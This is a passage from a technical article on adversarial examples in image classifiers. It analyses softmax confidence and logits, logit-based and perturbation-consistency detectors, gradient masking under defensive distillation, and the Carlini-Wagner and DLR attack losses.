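where *v* and *a* are constants for each class. Unless two classes have identical *v*, one class's logit outgrows all the others in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1. A higher temperature only delays this, because it divides a difference that grows without limit.

The theorem is about distant inputs, but an adversarial image is close to a real one. For a uniform mid-grey image, adding 8/255 to every value is equivalent to scaling by a factor of 1.06. When Hein and colleagues scaled images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%, the median factor was 1.5 for the digit network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Pixel values also cannot exceed 1, so an image cannot be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not directly apply to images. The idea still has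 some practical relevance, because at least 98.7% of the scaled noise images kept a confidence above 95% after the researchers moved their values back into the valid range.

With both small perturbations and distant inputs, the logits keep changing in a direction that the training data do not constrain. A distant input gets a large logit difference by being far from the training data, while an adversarial input gets one from a small change in a carefully chosen direction.

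An attacker can start from noise and follow the gradient. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports that this produced unrecognisable images for every digit class and every CIFAR-10 class, which networks classified with about 100% confidence, even those with adversarial training.

Other kinds of logits behave differently. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that measure how close the input is to a stored example:

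$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}.$$

Far from all the stored examples, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues proved that softmax then gives each of *K* classes a probability close to 1/*K*. Their theorem about ReLU networks uses the same softmax with different logits.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tested a simple RBF network on digits. FGSM caused it to misclassify 55.4% of them, but its average confidence in the mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Its class outputs were separate and did not have to sum to one, so the test changed the normalisation as well as the type of network. RBF networks are also poor at recognising new images, and attempts to train deeper versions produced high training error.

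### Probabilities that must sum to one

Softmax always distributes a total probability of 1 among the available classes, so a ten-class classifier cannot output "none of these" unless one of its classes has that meaning. According to Li and colleagues, a network that rules out all the classes but one must therefore give the remaining class high confidence, even if the input fits that class badly.

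Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 does not by itself produce high confidence. With ten classes, the highest probability must be at least 10%, and a network can meet the requirement by giving every class exactly 10%. High confidence also requires a large gap between the highest logit and the others. The logits can all be low, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. With three classes, for example, logits of −20, −25 and −30 give the first class a probability of 99.3%.

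The usual alternative to softmax is a separate sigmoid for each class, which turns the logit *z* into 1/(1 + e^−z) independently of the other classes. Logits of −20, −25 and −30 would then all give probabilities close to zero, meaning "none of these". Training with sigmoids gives the level of each logit a meaning it lacks in a softmax classifier.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two in networks for recognising handwritten digits, using 10,000 images of random noise. They drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of the values were outside the range of real images. They counted an error whenever a network gave any class a probability above 50%.

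| Model | Errors on noise | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with separate sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear model with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |

Replacing softmax with sigmoids removed a little under a third of the errors, and the remaining errors were almost as confident as before. The linear model, which kept softmax, had fewer errors than the deep network with sigmoids. The logits therefore seem to matter at least as much as the sum-to-one constraint, even on noise, where the lack of a "none of these" class should do the most harm.

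Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on adversarial digits. They trained two small networks of the same design, one with softmax and cross-entropy and the other with sigmoids and a separate binary loss for each class, and attacked both with FGSM. The sigmoid network had lower confidence on the attacked images, and they take this as verification that the constraint causes high confidence. Its accuracy was higher than the softmax network's at perturbation budgets below about 0.1, but lower at larger budgets, where it fell to nearly zero.

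Li and colleagues suggest that the requirement for softmax probabilities to sum to one makes the right class lose probability faster under a weak attack, but limits the wrong class under a stronger one, because its probability can rise only if others fall. This cannot directly cause the difference in accuracy, because for any given logits, softmax and sigmoids rank the classes in the same order and so predict the same one. The two networks must have learned different weights or given the attack different gradients. The comparison also changed the loss along with the output function, so it does not show which of them lowered the confidence. Li and colleagues chose FGSM, a weak attack, partly because a strong one might have hidden the contrast between their networks.

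### How much of the confidence is due to softmax

Softmax accounts for only a small part of the confidence in the linear example. The original image has a margin of 2.94 for the right class, and after a step of 1/255 the altered image has one of 2.96 for the wrong class. Any formula that converts margins into confidence and treats both classes alike must give the two images almost the same confidence. A softmax with a temperature of 4 gives 68% for both, so it lowers confidence on both images about equally.

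The exponential does affect how close to 100% the confidence gets. A formula without one, such as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{m}{1 + m}\right)$$

for a positive margin *m* of the predicted class, gives 87% for both images and 95% after a step of 2/255, where softmax gives 99.99%. The error would still be a confident one. A network trained with this formula would also learn different logits, so its actual confidence could be higher or lower.

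Hein and colleagues note that, in Bayesian decision theory, softmax is the correct function for turning logits from cross-entropy training into probabilities. This does not guarantee that the probabilities are accurate on inputs that training did not cover.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues provides evidence that the scale of the logits affects confidence. They trained digit networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The accuracy curves under FGSM crossed repeatedly, so the penalty had no clear effect on how often the attack succeeded. The confidence curves were clearly separate, although all the networks used softmax.

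Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence away from real images, again without replacing softmax. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images. For each noise image, the method searched nearby for the input that produced the highest confidence, then trained the network to lower its confidence there. Training included no adversarial versions of real images. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones under the PGD attack described above. Its last column gives the share of attacked images that would pass a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of real test images.

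| Dataset and training | Test error | Confidence on real images | Confidence on attacked images | Attacked images above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.51% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Digits, with noise search | 0.66% | 98.6% | 85.4% | 78.2% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 3.53% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN, with noise search | 3.52% | 97.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.87% | 94.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
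| CIFAR-10, with noise search | 8.44% | 94.8% | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 31.97% | 75.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100, with noise search | 32.24% | 72.8% | 86.3% | 97.5% |

The confidence on attacked images fell on every dataset, while the test error and the confidence on real images hardly changed. Softmax therefore does not inevitably produce near-certainty under attack. The search was essential to the drop in confidence, because training on the noise images alone left the average confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images at 100.0%.

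The improvement was less even than the averages suggest. If the 59% of attacked CIFAR-10 images above the threshold had a confidence close to 100%, the others must have averaged about 10%, the confidence of a network that treats all ten classes as equally likely. The new training seems to have removed the confidence entirely on some images and left it intact on most. Some of the low values may also reflect a failure of the attack, since PGD follows gradients, which are small where the network's output is flat. A stronger attack might have found confident errors there too.

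## What the softmax output hides and the raw logits show

Many of the attacked images described so far had confidences so close to 100% that they could hardly be distinguished by confidence, although their logits may have differed a great deal. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) claims that softmax hides such differences and so misleads anyone who judges an attack by its confidence.

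### One confidence for very different logits

The paper's main example is a photograph that ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, labels "arctic fox" with a confidence of 0.99. The researchers made three altered versions, and the network labelled all three "radio" with a confidence of 1. Their logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000, whereas no genuine image in ImageNet's validation set produced a logit above about 52 for any class, or above about 23 for "radio". All three logits were therefore far outside the normal range, and the largest was about 40 times the smallest, yet the confidence was the same. Ozbulak and colleagues call such images over-optimised.

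Their first lemma explains the constant confidence. It assumes limited-precision arithmetic, where δ is the smallest positive number the computer can represent. Once the top probability exceeds 1 − δ, the computer rounds it to 1, and raising the top logit further does not change the output. Without rounding, the lemma would be false, since softmax never gives exactly 1 for finite logits.

The margin (the gap between the top two logits) at which confidence rounds to 1 depends on the number format. When only two classes have non-negligible probability, confidence shown to two decimal places is 1.00 at margins of 5.3 or more. In 32-bit arithmetic, which most networks use or used until recently, the stored value rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, and in 64-bit arithmetic at about 37. Ordinary images can pass the 32-bit limit too. In the CIFAR-10 network that Ullah and Khojasteh measured,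 a tenth of the images had a margin of 21 or more.

The lemma also assumes the same precision near 0 as near 1. That is true of a fixed number of decimal places, but floating-point numbers are much finer near 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, the runner-up's probability stays above zero until the margin reaches about 100, so a reader of the full output can still recover margins that the top probability no longer reflects. Storing the logarithms of the probabilities avoids the problem almost entirely, because the differences between them equal the differences between the logits.

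In exact arithmetic, softmax discards only a constant added to all the logits. Everything else the fox example seems to show about softmax comes from rounding and from reading only one of the thousand probabilities.

### Two classes raised together

An attacker can also raise the logits without producing high confidence. Suppose the top two logits are 100 and 99.6 and the others are far lower. The margin is 0.4, so the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. Logits of 10 and 9.6 would give the same confidence if the other classes were again negligible. Someone who looks only at the confidence would see the same uncertain prediction in both cases.

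Ozbulak and colleagues produced images of this kind, which they call multi-class optimised, by following the gradients of two wrong classes at once. At every step they gave more weight to the class with the lower logit, which kept the confidence between 0.5 and 1 while both logits grew. Adding more classes lowers the confidence further, to about a third with three equal logits and a tenth with ten.

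They credit the idea to Carlini and Wagner and say the pair's attack also optimises the second most likely class. In fact, raising the second class increases the attack's penalty until the target has caught up.

The second lemma is meant to explain why the confidence can fall while the top logit rises. According to the lemma, raising the top logit does not raise the probability of that class if the logit of any other class with a non-zero probability rises by more. This is false as stated. In the cat photograph, the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. Raising cat by 1 and fox by 1.1 changes them to 5, 2 and 2.1. The probability of cat rises from 84% to 91%, because cat's lead over dog grows by 1 while its lead over fox shrinks by only 0.1.

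If the top logit rises by *a* and the logit of a rival with probability *p_t* rises by a larger amount *b*, the confidence falls only when

$$p_t\,(e^{\,b-a} - 1) > q\,(1 - e^{-a}),$$

where *q* is the combined probability of all the remaining classes. When *q* is practically zero, the condition always holds. This is the situation that the two-class attack creates, so the lemma is correct for the images it was meant to explain. Limited precision matters here only because it can round *q* down to exactly zero.

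### Confidence and transfer to other networks

Ozbulak and colleagues compared confidence with how well adversarial examples transferred to other networks, to show that confidence is a poor measure of an attack's strength. They took 2,500 ImageNet images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly and attacked each image on each network for about 500 steps. After every step, they recorded the top logit, the confidence and the attack's success on the other two networks.

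With VGG-16 as the source and ResNet-50 as the target, the confidence of the over-optimised images jumped to 100% almost immediately, while the share that transferred kept rising. The confidence of the two-class images stayed at about 60%, although more and more of them transferred. The other pairs of networks gave similar results. So an image with 100% confidence on its source network may not transfer, and an image with 60% confidence may transfer very well.

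The experiment is less convincing as evidence for the logits. The attack had no perturbation budget and only required pixels to remain valid colour values, so more steps could produce both higher logits and larger changes to the image. A larger change could by itself make an image more likely to fool a second network. Separating the two effects would require comparing images with equally large changes but different logits. The researchers also removed the 200 to 500 examples per pair of networks that had not transferred by the end, so the transfer rate reached 100% by construction.

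They say that limiting the distance would make the changes subtler but leave the results for logits and confidence unchanged. That seems unlikely for the most extreme logits. In the earlier linear example, changing every value by 1/255 moved the margin by 5.9. At that rate, reaching a logit of 4,000 would take a change more than twice the range of pixel values. Real networks can be steeper than this example, but a budget of 4/255 must still limit how far an attack can raise the logits.

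The two-class results are also evidence against using the top logit alone. Its average value was much lower when the attack targeted several classes, even though the images transferred. The paper concludes that a good measure would have to account for both the size of the logits and their distribution over the classes.

### Flagging unusually high logits

If genuine images never produce a logit of 4,000, a defender can simply reject any image that does. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, turned this into a detector. For each class, they collected the top logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. They then computed the 25th percentile *Q*₁ and the 75th percentile *Q*₃, and flagged any image whose top logit exceeded

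$$Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

The difference *Q*₃ − *Q*₁ is the interquartile range, and *k* sets how far the threshold lies above the normal range of logits. The rule requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, which is useful because the researchers found very different distributions for different classes and networks. Computing the thresholds requires one pass over the training data, and checking an image afterwards takes almost no computation.

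The table gives the share of genuine images that the rule wrongly flagged, the smallest *k* at which it flagged none, and the "coverage" at that *k*. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and network | False alarms, *k* = 1.5 | False alarms, *k* = 3 | Smallest *k* without false alarms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.1% | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 1.7% | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
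| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1.2% | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

False alarms are rare even at *k* = 3. There are none at the smallest *k*, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose that *k* using the same training and test images on which they counted the errors.

The researchers generated 500 adversarial examples for each class they studied (all ten in MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten random ones in ImageNet) and kept only the highest logit that any of them reached. Coverage is the share of the range from zero to this maximum that lies above the detector's threshold, averaged over the classes. The paper describes coverage as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but it doesn't measure that. With a threshold of 30 and a maximum of 150, coverage would be 80% even if 499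 of the 500 examples had a logit below 30 and went undetected. If the attacker raised the remaining example's logit to 1,500, coverage would rise to 98% without the detector catching any more examples.

Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the higher coverage on ImageNet to image resolution, because an attack that can change more pixels can raise the logits further. This is consistent with the accumulation of small changes described earlier, but the networks also differ, and coverage varies between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 at the same resolution.

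The researchers concede that an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it simply by constraining the logits while generating the example. In practice, stopping early may be enough. An altered fox image with a logit of 15 for "radio" and 5 for the runner-up would be within the range of genuine radio images, and if all other classes had negligible probability, its confidence would be 99.995%. The constraint does not make the attack harder, because a smaller logit generally requires a smaller change to the image. The researchers propose the detector as a first check that takes little compute, to be run before a more complex defence. It is reasonable for that purpose, though attacks such as DeepFool, which stop at the decision boundary, would rarely trigger it.

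A detector can also use all the logits. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, trained a small three-layer network to detect an existing classifier's mistakes from its logits. They treat adversarial examples as one case of a wider problem, because networks are also overconfident in ordinary errors and on inputs unlike the training data. Such a detector can learn patterns across the classes that the top probability doesn't reveal. But most of these patterns would also be present in the log-softmax probabilities. To show that softmax itself had lost something useful, one would have to train the same detector on those log-probabilities and find that it did worse.

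### Top logit, margin and confidence on ordinary images

Softmax discards only the common level of the logits, which has no defined meaning. Suppose someone modifies a network to subtract the largest logit from all of them before output. The predictions, probabilities, margins and training loss stay the same, but every image now has a top logit of exactly zero, so the interquartile rule can no longer flag anything.

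The top logit is informative in practice because of how people train networks. For each image, the gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, as in the cat example. A step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the last layer's weights for the different classes by amounts that sum to zero, so the average of these weights across classes stays at its initial value, usually close to zero. The average logit therefore also stays close to zero, and the top logit roughly measures how far the leading class is above the average. The loss does not require this, and optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately do not guarantee it.

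Even when the logits average zero, the top logit can be a bad guide to how clearly the network favours one class. Logits of 10, 9 and −19 have a higher top logit than 5, −2 and −3, but the top two logits are only 1 apart in the first set, which is close to a tie, and 7 apart in the second.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, compared these scores on unaltered images. They used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with a new last layer for each of four datasets, including outdoor scenes (Intel-Scene) and retinal scans (OCTMNIST). They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

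| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Intel-Scene | OCTMNIST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Logit margin | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.773 | 0.874 |
| Top logit | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.804 |

Confidence and margin perform almost equally well, as expected when two classes share most of the probability, because the two scores then rank images in the same order. The top logit is clearly worse on three of the four datasets. So removing the logits' common level, as softmax does, helps find ordinary mistakes, because that level is mostly noise for this task.

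The top logit is probably weak because some images raise the logits of several classes together. The networks' overall logit scale cannot be the cause, because multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number does not change how its images rank.

The margin between the top two logits contains information that confidence leaves out. At a confidence of 60%, the margin is 0.4 if the runner-up has the other 40%, but 4.1 if forty classes have 1% each. Guo and colleagues found that, among images with similar confidence, a vision transformer classifying ImageNet photographs tended to be underconfident on those with high margins, meaning it was right more often than its confidence indicated.

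They also tested which score works best for choosing a separate temperature for each image. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of images with similar confidence, weighted by group size. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ECE fell from 3.65% to 0.97% when the temperature depended on the confidence, to 0.91% with the top logit and to 0.52% with the margin. Using all the logits gave 0.87%, worse than the margin alone, which the researchers attribute to noise when there is little data to fit the temperatures. The margin gave the lowest ECE on all five networks they compared, but on the Wide-ResNet it beat the top logit by only 0.05 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

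The same researchers found the 0.68 correlation between margin and distance to the decision boundary, reported earlier, on unaltered images. A large margin on an attacked image can also suggest that the boundary is far away, but the image is on the wrong side of it. The margin may therefore still be informative about distance, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right. It also can't be used to detect the two-class attack, where it is 0.4, as it could be for an ordinary uncertain prediction. Logits of 100 and 99.6 have the same margin as logits of 10 and 9.6, and only their level distinguishes them.

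### Whether the answer survives small changes

Confidence, margin and top logit all come from one pass through the network. A defender can instead alter the image slightly and check whether the predicted label changes, which Kalita and Singh call perturbation consistency. They make six versions of each image, one each with a 2° rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score is the average of two numbers: the share of the six versions that keep the original label, and 1 minus the average change in confidence. Computing it requires seven passes and, in their measurements, took 8 to 15 times as long as a single pass.

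On ordinary images the extra work is wasted. The consistency score's average AUROC for finding mistakes, on the same networks as in the last table, was 0.819, below both confidence and margin. A simple inequality helps to explain this. Suppose a change to the image moves the logits by a vector Δ. For the label to change, the leader's fall and a rival's rise must together close the margin *m*, so

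$$m \;\le\; |\Delta_{\text{leader}}| + |\Delta_{\text{rival}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 .$$

The second step holds because the sum of two numbers is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares. So a label can change only if the margin is small or the logits move a long way. The margin is already known from the first pass, so consistency can add information only if the logits move by different amounts for right and wrong answers with the same margin. Kalita and Singh compared images with similar margins and found almost no such difference, with an AUROC of 0.515.

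They also use the inequality to certify images. From a set of unlabelled images, they estimate how far the six changes usually move the logits, then certify any new image whose margin is too large for this movement to overcome. With the permitted failure rate set at 5%, the method certified 23% of images, and the actual failure rate stayed below the limit in all 84 runs. The model classified 98.9% of the certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the others. The guarantee applies only to the six mild changes and to images like those used for the estimate, so it does not protect against an attacker who searches for the worst change.

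The scores rank differently on attacked images. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with 10 steps of PGD and measured how well each score separated unaltered images from attacked ones. They had predicted that consistency would do better than confidence. In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means that unaltered images tend to have the higher score. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by. With ten classes, it exceeds the top logit by at most 2.3, so it roughly measures the raw level. Feature drift, which Kalita and Singh call embedding drift, measures how far the six changes move the values that enter the last layer. Its sign is set so that more drift counts as evidence of an attack.

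| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Feature drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

A value of 0.023 means that the attacked image had the higher confidence in 97.7% of pairs, so a defender who distrusted unusually high confidence would have detected this attack very well at a budget of 8/255. Energy would have done about as well, with 97.8%. Softmax therefore hid practically nothing in this test that the raw level would have shown. The fox example needed logits so extreme that rounding removed the differences between them.

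The two kinds of check are also weaker at different perturbation budgets. Treating high confidence as a sign of attack works well at 8/255, where the attack can push an image far past the decision boundary, but poorly at 2/255, where the AUROC is only 0.63. The consistency score does better at 2/255, probably because many of the attacked images are still near the boundary and a slight blur or compression can move them back across it. At 8/255 the wrong answers have larger margins and are harder to change.

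Kalita and Singh found a similar advantage for consistency on images with added noise, where confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points. Consistency detected mistakes better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC, and checking only the effect of a blur worked better still. But when a detector that already used confidence was trained on other kinds of corruption, adding consistency hardly improved it on noisy images, so a defender would need labelled examples of similar noise.

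All these results assume an attacker who ignores the detector. Kalita and Singh also tested four of the networks against an attacker who takes it into account. This attack raises the loss for the right class but subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, whenever the six mild changes would alter the network's new answer or its confidence.

| Budget | λ | Attacks that changed the answer | AUROC of the consistency score |
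|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

They conclude that under this objective the attacker can fool the network or keep the answer stable, but rarely both. The rows for λ = 5 support this conclusion less than they seem to, because more than 90% of those attacks failed. The very low AUROC therefore mostly describes images that the network still classified correctly and that had become more stable. The rows for λ = 1 are more worrying for a defender, because at 8/255 the attacker still succeeded 86% of the time and the detector was not much better than chance.

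An attacker must at least accept a trade-off to evade the consistency check, but can evade a limit on the logits by stopping sooner. The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the attack used only 20 steps and a single objective. Kalita and Singh say that a stronger attack might break the trade-off, and they don't claim robustness.

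## How saturated softmax outputs make attacks fail

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss to choose the direction of every step. On a network with very large logit margins, the computer can round this gradient to zero. The attack then stops, although adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has made weak defences look strong because evaluators may conclude from a failed attack that the network is robust.

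### The gradient and the margin

For an image of class *y*, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\ln p_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Raising the logit *z*_k increases the second term at a rate of e^{z_k} divided by the sum, which is just *p*_k. The first term adds −1 when *k* is the correct class. The gradient with respect to each logit is therefore the probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - [k = y],$$

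where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, as in the earlier cat example. An attacker needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, which follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, \nabla_x z_k.$$

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − *p*_y, so the weight on the correct class's logit is always as large as all the other weights together. When the margin *m* is large, all the weights shrink roughly in proportion to e^−m.

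In exact arithmetic this would hardly affect PGD, which normally uses only the sign of the gradient. With two classes, multiplying all the logits by 100 would leave every sign unchanged, so PGD would take the same steps. The number format causes the problem. The table shows the two weights for a two-class network in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Margin | Exact size of both weights | Stored weight, correct class | Stored weight, wrong class |
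|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| 17 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of about 17, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 and the correct class's logit has zero weight in the loss gradient. PGD can still raise the wrong class's logit, but its steps are no longer chosen to lower the correct one. If the pixel gradients of the two logits were unrelated and normally distributed, such a step would still reduce the margin by about 71% as much as a step that used both gradients.

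At a margin of a little over 100, the wrong class's probability rounds to zero as well. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, its sign is zero, and PGD leaves the image at its random starting point. The evaluator therefore mistakes accuracy under faint random noise for accuracy under attack. The gradient can also round to zero at smaller margins, because backpropagation through the layers multiplies it by further small numbers.

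Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images and found that almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 before computing the loss. This left the network's predicted classes unchanged, but it restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

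### Defensive distillation

The first well-known case was defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. The defender trains a teacher network with a high softmax temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives to each training image. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. The probabilities contain more information than plain labels, for example that a certain 7 looks a little like a 1, and Papernot and colleagues hoped this would make the second network overfit less. After training, the defender resets the temperature to 1 and deploys the second network.

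Defensive distillation enlarges the logits. At a temperature of 100, logits must be about 100 times as large to produce the same probabilities, so training makes them grow, and they stay large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the absolute logits on handwritten digits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. If a logit margin of 4 grew in the same proportion, it would become 332, far beyond the point where the gradient rounds to zero.

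In early tests by its inventors, the defence sharply reduced the success rate of an attack that changes a small number of pixels by any amount. On digits, the rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also withstood FGSM.

In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke defensive distillation with a modified version of the few-pixel attack. The original attack ranked pixels by their effect on the logits, which caused a different problem from saturation. Changing a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has almost no effect on the probabilities, but the attack weighted it as heavily as the same change in a leading class's logit. Distillation magnified these irrelevant changes. Carlini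 and Wagner therefore ranked pixels by their effect on the softmax probabilities, first dividing the logits by the training temperature so that the gradients did not vanish. They also simplified the ranking formula.

With these changes, the attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images, up from 0.45%, by altering 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and altered 45 pixels on average. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they adapted the attack to distilled networks. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that distillation made the network safer.

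In their longer paper, attacks on the logits succeeded on every image, for both digits and CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation added almost no value. This is right for digits, where the size of the necessary change had practically no correlation with the temperature (−0.05). The conclusion is less clear for CIFAR-10. For a randomly chosen wrong class, the average largest change to any pixel value rose with distillation from 0.013 to 0.023, or from about 3/255 to 6/255. This is a real increase, but the attack stays within the current standard budget of 8/255.

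They also attacked the distilled network without using its gradient. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring a large margin for the wrong class. At a margin of 20, nearly all of these examples transferred to another ordinary network, and at 40 they all transferred to the distilled one.

### Whether the attack has a target

*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) argues that no sophisticated attack was necessary. In a targeted attack on the cross-entropy loss, the weight on the target class's logit is that class's probability minus 1. This is close to −1 on a saturated network, so the attack has a large gradient to follow. But in an untargeted attack, the weight on the correct class's logit tends to zero.

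One test of this effect used a network that only had to tell 3s from 7s, distilled at a temperature of 30. Untargeted FGSM and its iterative version failed on most images, while the targeted versions of both succeeded. This was surprising because, with only two classes, "not a 3" and "a 7" are the same goal.

With two classes, the targeted and untargeted gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign should therefore take the same steps in both cases. Any difference in success must come from rounding and is not evidence that the network resists untargeted attacks.

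Katzir and Elovici nevertheless claim to prove that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks, which is true only of attacks on the raw cross-entropy loss. They also draw a larger conclusion, that blocking targeted attacks would make a network unable to learn, but this does not follow. Robustness depends on how strongly the logits respond to the pixels, while training needs only a gradient that reaches the weights. A network can have that gradient and still respond weakly to small changes in the image, as adversarially trained networks do to some extent.

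Carlini and Wagner report one result that saturation doesn't neatly explain. Distillation remained effective against FGSM even when the attacker divided the logits by the temperature, and they could not explain why. FGSM takes only one step, and its targeted version reached a random wrong class on just 42% of images even for an ordinary digit network, so the attack may have been too weak for dividing the logits to make a visible difference. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have settled the question.

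### A loss on logit differences

Dividing by the temperature requires the attacker to find a suitable temperature. The more general repair is to leave softmax out of the attack. In the untargeted form that Croce and Hein use, the Carlini-Wagner loss is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i.$$

The logit-difference loss is the strongest rival class's logit minus the correct class's logit. It is negative while the model's answer is right and positive once it is wrong. Its gradient is −1 for the correct class's logit and +1 for the strongest rival's, however far apart the two logits are, so softmax saturation does not affect it.

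Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on ordinary digit-recognition networks, two of which differ only in whether they subtract logits or softmax probabilities. When the attacker had to reach the most difficult wrong class, the logit version found an adversarial example every time, while the probability version did so in only 18% to 53% of cases, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within the valid range. Saturation can therefore hinder an attack even on a network with no defence.

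The attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty for failing to fool the network. Near the original image, the probability of the wrong class barely responds to changes in the pixels, so the constant has to be very large. For one probability-based loss, it averaged a million. Once the image moves, the probability responds strongly, and the same constant makes the penalty far outweigh the size of the change. Using the wrong class's logit avoids this problem because the logit changes almost linearly between the original and the adversarial image, so a single constant works throughout.

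### The difference-of-logits ratio

The Carlini-Wagner loss still depends on the scale of the logits. If someone multiplies all the logits by 100, the loss grows a hundredfold, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They propose the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here *r* is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes neither the network's answers nor the DLR. The constant cancels within each difference, and the multiplier cancels between the numerator and denominator. For the cat photograph, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the DLR is −2/3. With logits of 400, 200 and 100 it is still −2/3, although the cross-entropy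 gradient has vanished.

The denominator also steers the attack. While the answer is right, the loss rises when the second-largest logit approaches the largest and the third stays behind, so the attack concentrates on a single rival. For an attack on a chosen class *t*, the formula becomes

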